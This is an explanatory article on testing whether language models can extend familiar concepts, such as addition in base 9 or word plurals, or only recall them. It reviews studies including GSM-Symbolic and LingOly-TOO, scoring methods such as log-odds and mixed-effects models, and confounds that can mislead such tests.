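# Testing whether AI models can extend a familiar concept or only recall it

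## What it means to extend a concept

A concept extension probe tests a language model on a concept it already handles well, in a setting where the usual cues are missing or misleading. For example, a model that adds ordinary numbers correctly might be given a sum in an unusual number system, or a model that writes good Python might be given the same task in a rarely used programming language. Researchers compare scores on the familiar and altered versions, and use the difference to estimate how much of the original success came from grasping the concept and how much from having seen similar material before. The term covers work that also goes by several other names.

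### Three routes to a correct answer

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. The program predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the values to raise the probability of what actually came next. Post-training follows. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) describes a common sequence for models meant to reason, in which developers fine-tune the model on problems with worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts whose final answers pass an automatic check. These steps push the model towards the right output but do very little to determine how it produces that output. A model could get better at "27 + 62 =" by storing "89" or by acquiring some general way to add.

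There is more than one way to reach a correct answer, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with items from well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). One item asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. This requires recall, because nobody could derive the answer, "appeal to ignorance", from the question without having met the label before. Another item says that Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and offers options including a race track, the desert and populated areas. General knowledge is enough here, because "people" and "populated areas" go together in ordinary text, and the solver can pick the right option from that association without any chain of steps. A third item describes a study in which a special education programme helped young children, concludes that the programme would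 help all children, and asks for the flaw. The solver has to work out what the argument assumes and test the options against it.

Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "reasoning" for this last kind of search, in which each step depends on the one before and the solver must also judge when to stop. Adding two numbers by a fixed procedure is simpler than that, so "rule use" is a better name for the third route, which is getting the answer from a general rule, with or without searching. Neither remembering the item nor associating loosely uses the rule, so "recall" can refer to either when the contrast is with working out an answer.

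Models sometimes need to recall. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) point out that a network should learn addition as a rule but probably has to memorize the capital of France, and that English verbs require both ("jump" becomes "jumped" by rule, "go" becomes "went" by memory). In their simple mathematical model, each training example is a list *x* of *d* random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a hidden rule, sign(*w*·*x*/√*d*), where *w* is a fixed list of weights. With probability ε, the label is a coin toss, which represents an isolated fact. They score the trained network separately on the coin-toss examples it has already seen and on new inputs that follow the rule. A network with enough spare capacity can do well on both. The training data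 doesn't mark which labels are facts, and a network could get a perfect score on old examples by memorizing them all, so new inputs are needed to test whether it has learned the rule.

In practice, it is hard to know which inputs are new to a model. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. Nwadike and colleagues also describe a milder form, in which the training data contain very many questions of the same type. A model trained on only three school mathematics problems may have to work out the fourth, but after ten thousand it may answer the next one by completing a familiar pattern.

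*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40 percent of the words in known riddles and looked at how they continued. Six of the nine reproduced the riddle about something that has cities but no houses almost word for word. The models that reproduced more riddles were also better at solving them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. That fits retrieval but doesn't prove it, because with only nine models, the stronger ones may both remember more and reason better.

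Editing the question is a more direct way to tell whether a model is recalling an answer or working it out. This logic appears in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026). After a small edit that changes the question's meaning, a model relying on memory will tend to repeat the old answer, while a model that works the answer out should change it. The second model should also stay correct when the question is paraphrased, but the first may fail.

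### A sum in base 9

Arithmetic in an unusual base is an edit of the first kind, and it is small enough to check by hand. Ordinary notation, base 10, uses the digits 0 to 9, and each place is worth ten times the one to its right. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. So "27" in base 9 means two nines and seven ones, or 25 in base 10, and "62" means six nines and two ones, or 56.

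The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. In base 10, the right-hand column gives 7 + 2 = 9 and the left-hand column gives 2 + 6 = 8. In base 9, the right-hand column also adds up to nine, but there is no digit for nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is nine again, so one writes another 0 and carries 1. The result, 100, means one eighty-one, no nines and no units. Converting the numbers to base 10 confirms this, since 25 + 56 = 81.

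A model answering from its memory of everyday sums will produce 89, which is not a valid numeral in base 9. A model that applies addition and the place-value rule for carrying will produce 100. The method is ordinary column addition, except that the carry comes at nine instead of ten. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) alters eleven tasks in a similar way, keeping the reasoning procedure the same but changing the mapping from inputs to outputs.

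Some sums cannot be used to distinguish the two routes. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both bases because nothing carries. A wrong answer also does not always indicate recall. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models sums in base 7, where 5 + 6 is 14 (one seven and four), and marked the answer 11 as wrong. But 11 is the right quantity written in base 10. A model could reach it by remembering that 5 + 6 = 11, or by adding correctly and then failing to convert the result to base 7. In the base-9 example, the right quantity written in base 10 would be 81, which is a different mistake from 89.

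### The wug test

Psychologists had used the same method on children long before. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko tested whether children who use English word endings correctly know rules or have only memorized the forms. She used invented words such as "gutch", because a child who gives the plural "gutches" cannot have memorized it, as they might have memorized "witches". In the best-known item, the experimenter showed the child a drawing of a bird-like creature, called it a wug, then showed two of them and left the child to finish a sentence with the plural. The children were between four and seven years old, and Berko used the answers of twelve adults as the standard.

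Ninety-one percent of the children said "wugs", and the same proportion could give the plural of the real word "glass". But only 36 percent could give the plural of "tass", an invented word built on the pattern of "glass", and only 28 percent could for "niz". Instead, 62 percent of the children said "one tass, two tass", with conviction. They knew the word "glasses" but not the rule that produces it. Researchers who test language models would now describe this as a gap of 55 percentage points between the familiar version, "glass", and the altered one, "tass".

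Berko was also careful in interpreting the correct answers. English does not allow an *s* sound after a *g* at the end of a word, so a child who knew only that plurals end in a hissing sound would automatically get "wugs" right. After the endings of "lun", "tor" and "kra", English allows either an *s* or a *z* sound (compare "hence" and "hens"), so the child has to choose. Between 79 and 86 percent chose correctly, which is better evidence that children know the rule than their success with "wugs".

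Testing a language model on invented material rules out recall of the item itself, but the model may still recall something similar. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, gave a wug test to six models and 160 people in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models formed plurals of unseen words about as accurately as people did. They did better in Spanish and English than in Catalan and Greek. This order fits the size of each language's community, used as a proxy for the amount of training text, more closely than it fits the complexity of the grammar. The experimenters made their words by changing the first consonant of real ones, as in "rospital" and "bocket". A model could produce "rospitals" by applying a general rule or by copying "hospitals", and the test can't distinguish between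 the two.

### A ladder of changes

Berko changed only the words, but researchers testing language models have changed much more. It helps to sort their changes by roughly how much of the familiar setting they remove.

| What changes | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | A word problem about Anna's 12 apples | The same problem about Tariq's 37 tiles |
| Rules | 27 + 62 in base 10 | 27 + 62 in base 9 |
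| Notation | 44 + 22 in digits | The same sum in Italian number words |
| Language or material | A program in Python | The same program in a language with few users |
| Domain | Honesty with a customer about a product | Honesty with a colleague about a failed experiment |

The notation row comes from *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), which gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The subject also applies beyond arithmetic, as in the last row, because developers hope that values a model learns in one kind of situation will extend to others.

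Problems that require extending a concept further are not always harder. In a number-puzzle experiment in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, solved every problem regardless of the number base. Yet newer models had trouble when the numbers got longer and the rules stayed the same. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (both from 2025) added pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits and had to write just the answer. Most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits, and the only model that stayed accurate at every length could run code. Slipped carries and misaligned digits accounted for 62.9 percent of GPT-5's mistakes and 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's. These mistakes seem to come from carrying out some version of the addition procedure unreliably,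 rather than from reciting answers.

Research on this question is scattered under several overlapping labels. Wu and colleagues use "counterfactual evaluation," but warn that others use "counterfactual" for "what if" questions about events in an otherwise ordinary world. "Robustness" usually refers to whether performance survives changes in the input. "Out-of-distribution generalization" means success on material unlike the training data, which is vague unless someone specifies how the material differs. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) combines two of these labels in a "counterfactual robustness" test, which gave two small models premises that contradicted known facts. Their accuracy fell from 74.8 and 64.2 percent to 41.2 and 36.0 percent.

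### Understanding, over a stated range

People can argue endlessly about whether a model understands addition unless they first define "understand". For these tests, a workable definition is the ability to apply a concept correctly across a stated range of unfamiliar settings. This definition does not depend on whether the model is conscious or has inner experience.

The range has to be stated because no finite set of right answers determines a single rule. In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this with an invented operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who had only added smaller numbers would have given the same answers under either rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this problem to a small language model fine-tuned on arithmetic. The model learned local regularities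 of addition, but its accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in training. This result needs some care to interpret, because longer numbers test both the ability to represent the numeral and the ability to carry out addition on it.

Within any range, a model can succeed to different degrees. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting "co-exist in a continuum", and repeated attempts show one way this can happen. Liu and colleagues gave a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek 50 additions of three-digit numbers in base 7, with the carrying rule written into the prompt. It got 8 percent right on the first try, and 98 percent right at least once in 32 tries. Most of that increase is what repetition alone would produce, since a model with an independent 8 percent chance on every try would solve about 93 percent of the problems within 32 tries. Blind guessing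 among several hundred possible sums would do far worse, so the model had some grasp of the procedure, but it was too unreliable for a user who needed one dependable answer. On base-7 multiplication with numbers of seven digits or more, the same model failed every problem on all 32 tries.

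## How a probe is built and scored

### Building the two versions

A tester first chooses a concept and a familiar version of it that the model handles well. If a model can't add in base 10, its failure in base 9 is weak evidence about whether it can extend the concept. The tester then changes one thing about the familiar version and keeps everything else fixed, including the wording, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the answer format.

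Changing a rule without also adding work is harder than it sounds. Suppose a tester changes addition problems from base 10 to base 9, using only the digits 0 to 8 so that the same sums make sense in both. Of the 81 possible pairs of right-hand digits, 28 produce a carry in base 10 and 36 do in base 9. The sum 27 + 62, for example, needs no carries in base 10 but two in base 9. A fairer choice is 27 + 35, which carries once in each base and gives 62 in base 10 and 63 in base 9.

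Next, the tester confirms that the same steps still solve the altered version. For column addition this follows from the mathematics, but other material needs expert judgment. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition, by consistently swapping letters in each puzzle's language. Careless swaps can ruin a puzzle. In Turkish, for example, the vowel in some suffixes depends on the vowel before it, so a solver must be able to see which vowels belong together. The team therefore wrote rules for permissible swaps by hand for each puzzle, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that a sample of the rewritten puzzles could still be solved by the same reasoning.

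The tester also adds a simple question to check that the model understands the altered rule. In base 9, the tester could ask which number follows 28. The answer is 30. A model that answers 29 isn't counting in base 9, so its wrong sums are weak evidence about its ability to add. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), similarly recommends that when a test depends on a skill it isn't meant to measure, testers should test that skill separately and adjust the score.

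Each altered version should contain one change, but a test may need several altered versions. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, studied models that estimate a droplet's speed from a video with a ruler in the frame. The right answer depends on how far the droplet moves in the image, the scale on the ruler and the frame rate. If the tester relabels the ruler so that every length doubles, the reported speed should double. If it doesn't change, the model may have tracked the droplet and ignored the ruler, or ignored the whole video and given a default number.

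The mathematical treatment assumes that the reported speed is proportional to *v*₁^θ₁ · *v*₂^θ₂ · *v*₃^θ₃, where the *v*s are the three inputs and each exponent θ measures how strongly the report depends on that input, with zero meaning not at all. Multiplying the inputs by *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ changes the report by a factor *r*, where log *r* = θ₁ log *a*₁ + θ₂ log *a*₂ + θ₃ log *a*₃. Each altered version gives one equation in three unknowns, so the tester needs at least three independent changes. Relabelling the ruler more drastically doesn't help, because it only gives the same equation again.

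### Four scores

Let *F* be accuracy on the familiar version and *A* accuracy on the altered version. Four quantities are useful:

- The gap is *F* − *A*.
- The share of accuracy retained is *A* / *F*.
- Accuracy given comprehension is the number of items with both the check and the altered question right, divided by the number with the check right.
- The model's excess gap is (*F* − *A*) for the model minus (*F* − *A*) for people who faced the same change.

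In an example with invented numbers, a model attempts 200 sums in both base 10 and base 9, and every sum requires one carry in each base. It gets 190 right in base 10 (95 percent) and 120 right in base 9 (60 percent), a gap of 35 percentage points. It therefore retains 63 percent of its base 10 accuracy. It passes the comprehension check on 150 items and gets 114 of those (76 percent) right in base 9. People score 94 percent in base 10 and 82 percent in base 9, a gap of 12 points, so the model's excess gap is 23 points.

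The 76 percent should be compared with the model's base 10 accuracy on the same 150 items, since they may be easier than the rest. If the model got 144 of them right in base 10, or 96 percent, a gap of 20 points remains even where it seems to have grasped the rule. The retained share can also mislead when guessing is possible. On a test with four options per question, a model that falls from 100 percent to 25 percent has retained a quarter of its accuracy but may be doing no better than chance.

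With 200 questions, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The two versions of a question also tend to be hard or easy together. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) handles this with a mixed-effects analysis that gives each question its own baseline difficulty.

Some tests have several altered versions of each question. *Position* (2025) subtracts the average score on the altered versions from the score on the original wording. Khouja and colleagues also report a stricter score that counts only the worst result among each question's versions. GPT-5 averaged 0.48 on the rewritten puzzles but only 0.29 by the stricter measure. Part of such a drop is expected even if the versions are equally hard, because a model with an independent 90 percent chance of answering each of six versions correctly would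 get all six right only 53 percent of the time.

### Near 0 and 100 percent

The same gap in percentage points can mean different things depending on how well the model scores on the familiar version. A model that scores 5 percent there can't lose more than five points. A fall from 99 to 89 percent means eleven times as many errors, while a fall from 55 to 45 percent means only about a fifth more.

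Log-odds account for this. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each of the three drops below is ten percentage points.

| Drop in accuracy | Odds before and after | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 89% | 99 to 8.1 | 2.50 |
| 55% to 45% | 1.22 to 0.82 | 0.40 |
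| 12% to 2% | 0.136 to 0.020 | 1.90 |

Such a scale is preferable because accuracy usually stands in for an underlying skill, and the relationship between the two is probably nonlinear. *Discourse on measurement* uses memory as an example. Experimental treatments can have additive effects on the strength of a memory but unequal effects on the percentage of items people recall.

The choice of scale can reverse a comparison with people. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model falls from 98 to 90 percent and people fall from 70 to 50. People lose more in percentage points (20 against 8), but the model loses about twice as much in log-odds (1.69 against 0.85). *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control*, a study of human memory for sounds, repeated its analysis of response times under several plausible transformations because of a similar ambiguity. The same precaution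 makes sense here. In the human trial by Khouja and colleagues, the models' average loss was about twice people's on either scale.

Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0 or 100 percent, and equal steps in log-odds may not be equal steps in skill. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) used a slightly different curve, the probit, which follows from assuming that the difficulty of test images has a bell-shaped distribution.

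Another approach compares a model's drop in accuracy with the drop expected of a typical model that starts from the same score. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of one model that drops from 80 to 75 percent and another that drops from 90 to 76. The second loses more but still scores higher on the altered test. The paper defines "effective robustness" as a model's accuracy on the altered test minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the standard test. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fits that prediction for a group of image classifiers, with predicted log-odds equal to 0.76 times the original log-odds, minus 1.49. A classifier that starts at 80 percent should score about 39 percent on the altered images, and one that starts at 90 percent should score about 54. For language models, this method would need many reference models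 tested on both the standard and altered versions.

### Other reasons for a gap

A large gap fits the idea that a model relied on recall, but it has several other possible causes.

The altered version may be harder for anyone. Testers can match the two versions on features such as the number of carries, and they can measure how much worse people do on the altered one. Subtracting that gap from the model's may overcorrect, though, because people have used base 10 all their lives. Part of their difficulty with base 9 comes from habit, which is close to what the tester wants to detect in the model.

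Wrong answers may also come from ambiguous instructions. "Add 27 and 62 in base 9" could mean that both numbers are already in base 9, which gives 100, or that they are ordinary numbers and only the answer should be in base 9, which gives 108. A tester who finds many 108s among the wrong answers should first suspect that the question is unclear. Trying several wordings and showing the question to people both help. Tests that insert a supposedly irrelevant sentence carry the same risk, because a reasonable reader may think the sentence matters.

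Answer format can also affect scores. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", making that the correct choice. Accuracy fell by 10 to 93 percent across 16 models, and several scored below chance. The researchers interpret this as a failure of reasoning once recall is blocked. But a model that didn't know the answer and guessed would score at chance. Scores below chance suggest that something drew the models towards the wrong options. A general tendency to avoid "none" would do that, even in a model that could reject each wrong option separately. A useful control would offer the same phrase on very easy questions and check whether models choose it when it is correct.

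A model can also reach its length limit before it answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to low reasoning effort, gave empty responses to 1,208 of the 6,995 questions in *LingOly-TOO* because its reasoning used up the allowed length. The researchers counted these as wrong, but leaving them out did not change the model's rank. If the altered version of a question needs longer reasoning than the original, a length limit alone can create a gap between the two scores. Bean and colleagues suggest testing format skills separately and allowing retries.

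Tokenization is a less visible problem. Before a language model processes text, a program divides it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Familiar words tend to form a few useful tokens, while scrambled ones may break up awkwardly. Khouja and colleagues tested this with Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model, by putting dashes between letters or making every character its own token.

| Splitting | Original puzzles | Rewritten puzzles |
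|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| One character per token | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Neither method improved the scores on the rewritten puzzles, so the researchers argue that token splitting alone does not explain the gap. That seems right, but the dashes also shrank the gap from 3.7 points to 0.6, mostly by lowering the score on the originals. Familiar tokens may give the model access to its stored knowledge of a language, which would make the effects of splitting and recall hard to separate. All the scores are also very low. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) compares mathematics scores across languages. Its statistical analysis includes both how finely each language's text is split and how much web text there is in that language, so it estimates the two effects separately.

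Finally, a model may give the familiar answer even though it knows the rule. It might correctly say that 30 follows 28 in base 9 and then write 89, the base-10 answer, for 27 + 62. To detect this, testers can take the items where the model passed the comprehension check and count how many wrong answers match the familiar one. They can also replace the nine digits with invented symbols, so that there is no familiar answer to recall, though the symbols may add some difficulty of their own.

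### When a pass misleads

A high score on the altered version can be just as hard to interpret, because that version may also have been in the training data. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so success in those bases is weaker evidence than success in base 9, though base 9 exercises exist too. To reduce this risk, testers can generate new questions or keep some unpublished. Khouja and colleagues obtained five 2025 Olympiad problems before the problems went online. All four models they tested still did worse on the rewritten versions (Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 25 to 15 percent), so memorized answers cannot explain the whole gap.

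A model may also score points without using the altered rule. If a tester picks two-digit base-9 numbers at random, about 24 percent of the sums involve no carrying and come out the same in base 9 and base 10. A model that ignored the words "in base 9" and added correctly in base 10 would therefore score about 24 percent. It would score zero on the invented test above, where every sum involves carrying.

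Khanbayov and colleagues call this kind of score a blind baseline and derive an upper limit for it. The ruler in their videos showed the true scale, half the true scale or double the true scale, each equally often. Any given answer can match at most one of these scales, so a model that ignores the ruler can be right at most a third of the time on average. The three models they tested scored at or near zero when asked to read the scale, because each kept answering with a few round values that matched none of the three scales.

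Leftover clues are harder to calculate in advance, so testers can look for them with a no-context control. The tester removes information that a solver needs and runs the questions again. Any success above chance must then come from another source. When Khouja and colleagues removed the material a solver would use to work out a language's rules, GPT-4o still scored 8 percent on the original puzzles but only 2 percent on the rewritten ones. It could, for instance, translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any help from the puzzle. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, scored 5 and 3 percent. Rewriting the letters therefore removed most of what GPT-4o could get from prior knowledge, and somewhat less of what Llama could.

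A no-context control measures how well one model does without the information, while a calculated baseline gives an upper bound on how well any model could do without it. A low result on either makes a pass on the full question more convincing, but neither shows how the model reached its answer once it had the information.

### How often benchmarks include these controls

Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, but only 32.4 percent compared results with a human baseline, and only 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These figures are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read.

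The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, many of which need a human comparison less than a probe does. It also gives no figures for comprehension checks or no-context controls. Khanbayov and colleagues surveyed a narrower group, tests that change an input and measure the response, and found that none reported the score a model would get by ignoring the input.

Comparing scores across tests is another way to check validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on tests of the same ability should converge, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others. If a base-9 probe measures a grasp of place value, models that do well on it should also do well in base 11, and base-9 scores should correlate more strongly with base-11 scores than with scores on a test of following format instructions. Bean and colleagues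 found that 35.2 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

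## Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details

The mildest tests keep the concept and its rules but change details such as the name of the person buying apples, the number of apples, or whether the question mentions that some of the apples are small. These changes shouldn't matter to a solver who worked out the original answer, so a drop in accuracy looks like a sign of recall. The best-known drops come from 2024 models, and researchers have since disputed their size and cause.

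### Fifty versions of every question

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) started with 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. In one of them, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62. The solver has to find how many balls came in the tube, which is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

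The researchers turned each question into a template. In the question about Sophie, the name, the relative and the four numbers became blanks, each with a list or range of permitted values, and a condition ensured that the toys added up to the total. A program then filled in the blanks to produce 50 variants of each question, for a total of 5,000 questions, or 50 tests of 100 questions each. The team gave them to 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

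Another set, called NoOp (for "no operation"), adds a statement to each problem that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

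The preprint of the paper, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), lists scores for every model. These are five of them, in percent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

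Changing the names and numbers lowered most models' accuracy by a few points and GPT-4o's by almost nothing. Adding an irrelevant statement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9 to 63.1 percent and the smaller models' accuracy by far more. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

They also changed names and numbers separately. Gemma2-9b-it scored 88.6 percent with new names only, 83.1 with new numbers only and 79.1 with both. Its score rose slightly with new names, which doesn't fit well with the simplest account of contamination. If the model had stored whole questions word for word, new names might have lowered its score too.

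In another experiment, the prompt's eight worked examples were all variants of the question that followed, but without its irrelevant statement, so a model could get the right answer by copying their steps. The examples hardly helped Phi-3-medium (29.4 to 30.2 percent) or Llama3-8b-instruct (18.6 to 19.6). But Gemma2b rose from 4.7 to 48.3 percent and Mistral-7b-v0.1 from 16.2 to 62.5, although both were weaker than the other two on ordinary questions. These two were base models, without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Perhaps they scored higher because they simply copied the steps, while the instruction-tuned models tried to use everything in the question.

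### How much of the drop was chance

Scores also varied across the 50 tests. Gemma2-9B's best and worst results were more than 12 points apart, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But scores on 100-question tests also vary by chance. If each answer were an independent draw with a 79.1 percent chance of being right, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation for Gemma2-9b-it was 3.0 points.

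Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made a broader statistical criticism in 2025, and Mirzadeh and colleagues reply to it in the preprint's appendix. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They think a true reasoner would get every variant of a question right if it understood the question and every variant wrong if it didn't, so its score should hardly vary.

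This disagreement is partly about what to measure. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) defines the "accessibility" of a question as the probability that a model answers it correctly across reasonable wordings. Testers can estimate it from the share of rewordings the model gets right. Suppose two models both average 50 percent. One might have an accessibility of 1 on half the questions and 0 on the rest, while the other has 0.5 on all of them. Only the first behaves like Mirzadeh and colleagues' ideal solver, but the average doesn't show this. The definition covers rewordings, not new numbers, but the same calculation works for variants of a template.

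Długosz and colleagues reran the main test on 20 of the original models, all with publicly available weights, and found that real models fall somewhere in between. On 56 of the 100 templates, gemma-2-27b-it either got the original and all 50 variants right or got them all wrong. gemma-7b did so on only 10 templates.

Variants of one template are not independent evidence. A model that doesn't know to subtract the other toys from Sophie's total will probably fail most versions of the question, so one weakness can be counted up to 50 times. Treating the 5,000 answers as unrelated makes the results look more precise than they are. Having only 100 original questions also limits the precision, however many variants the program produces.

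Długosz and colleagues handled this with a mixed-effects model, which they write as *Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)*. "Correct" records whether an answer was right, and "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term "(1|Id)" gives each template its own baseline difficulty. In ordinary notation, for a question from template *q*:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *u*_*q* + *b* · Variant

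Here *a* is the model's general level, *u*_*q* is how much easier or harder template *q* is than usual, and *b* is the shift for a variant. If *b* is zero, new names and numbers make no difference. The researchers refitted this equation 2,000 times for each language model, each time on a random draw of templates, keeping all versions of a template together. The spread of the 2,000 estimates of *b* shows how much the result depends on which templates were in the test.

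Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, but the drop was statistically significant for only eight. Running 20 tests at the usual threshold should produce about one false alarm by chance. After a correction for this, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0 to 39.7 percent, remained significant.

A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. Scores fell by an average of 5.3 points across the 20 models, and with 100 original questions, a fall of that size in a single model is hard to distinguish from chance. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, which suggests a small real decline, but the 19 results are not independent because all the models answered the same questions and many belong to the same families.

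Some of the published scores also look wrong. The preprint gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the variants, 25.6 percent, with the same spread to two decimal places. Four other pairs of models also have identical scores and spreads. Długosz and colleagues got 47.7 percent for Gemma-7b and 22.8 percent for the instruction-tuned version. They suspect that model files had changed since the first study, but five exact matches look more like a copying error.

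### Larger numbers

If the decline is real, harder arithmetic may explain it. In the original question about Sophie, the total is 62 and the answer is 14. The template only allows totals of 100 or more and answers of 85 or more, so every variant needs harder arithmetic than the original. Długosz and colleagues found a shift towards larger numbers across the whole set, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase.

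They measured the load of a question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, a sum that grows by one for each extra digit. For Sophie's 31, 8, 9 and 62, it comes to 5.1. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, which comes to 7.4. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added the first three numbers of that variant and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from its sum, rather than its sum from 238, and wrote that the problem must contain an error. The wrong sum is an arithmetic mistake, but the reversed subtraction shows that the model also set up the problem incorrectly.

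The researchers then added this load to the equation for the eight models with significant drops. For four of those models, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions. The model got 98.9 percent of the calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the variants. Small differences in accuracy add up over several steps. If a question takes four calculations and any slip spoils the answer, about 4.3 percent of answers would be wrong on GSM8K and 6.6 percent on the variants. That would account for roughly two of the eight points this model lost.

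Długosz and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt to see what made the drops disappear. They reworded the solutions, laid them out under headings for what is given and what to find, or wrote them as short Python programs so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of these formats.

Phi-2 had by far the largest drop in accuracy, but when it wrote simple programs, it scored 63.0 percent on the originals and 66.6 percent on the variants. It could evidently set up the altered problems but not calculate the answers reliably. Two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, lost accuracy only under the original prompt format and showed no sensitivity to larger numbers under that format. The researchers found no explanation for these two models' losses other than patterns learned in training.

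The reanalysis covers older models with at most 27 billion adjustable values, and it leaves out the NoOp questions, where the drops were much larger.

### When is a detail irrelevant?

The NoOp results depend on the added statement being irrelevant, and the published examples vary in this respect. In one, Liam buys supplies at stated prices, and the question is what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The bill is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 percent and answered $261.90. This is clearly a mistake, since last year's prices don't affect what he owes now.

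In another example, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3. The task is to find how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1-mini and o1-preview left out the donated items and got $39. The word "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the question, so a careful person might well do the same.

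A replication in March 2026 tested how much this matters. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the NoOp questions, so the replication rebuilt them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting statement for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 of the statements were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classified each usable statement as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. Only 117 were classified as irrelevant. One of them offered a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, which didn't apply because the customer in the question bought fewer. Another statement, that a later review had changed three of a basketball player's three-point shots to two-pointers, was not classified as irrelevant because it plausibly changes the score.

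On the unfiltered questions, the replication found almost the same drop as the original study. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The replication used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study came out, so the cause of that model's large drop must lie in the questions, not in later progress in AI.

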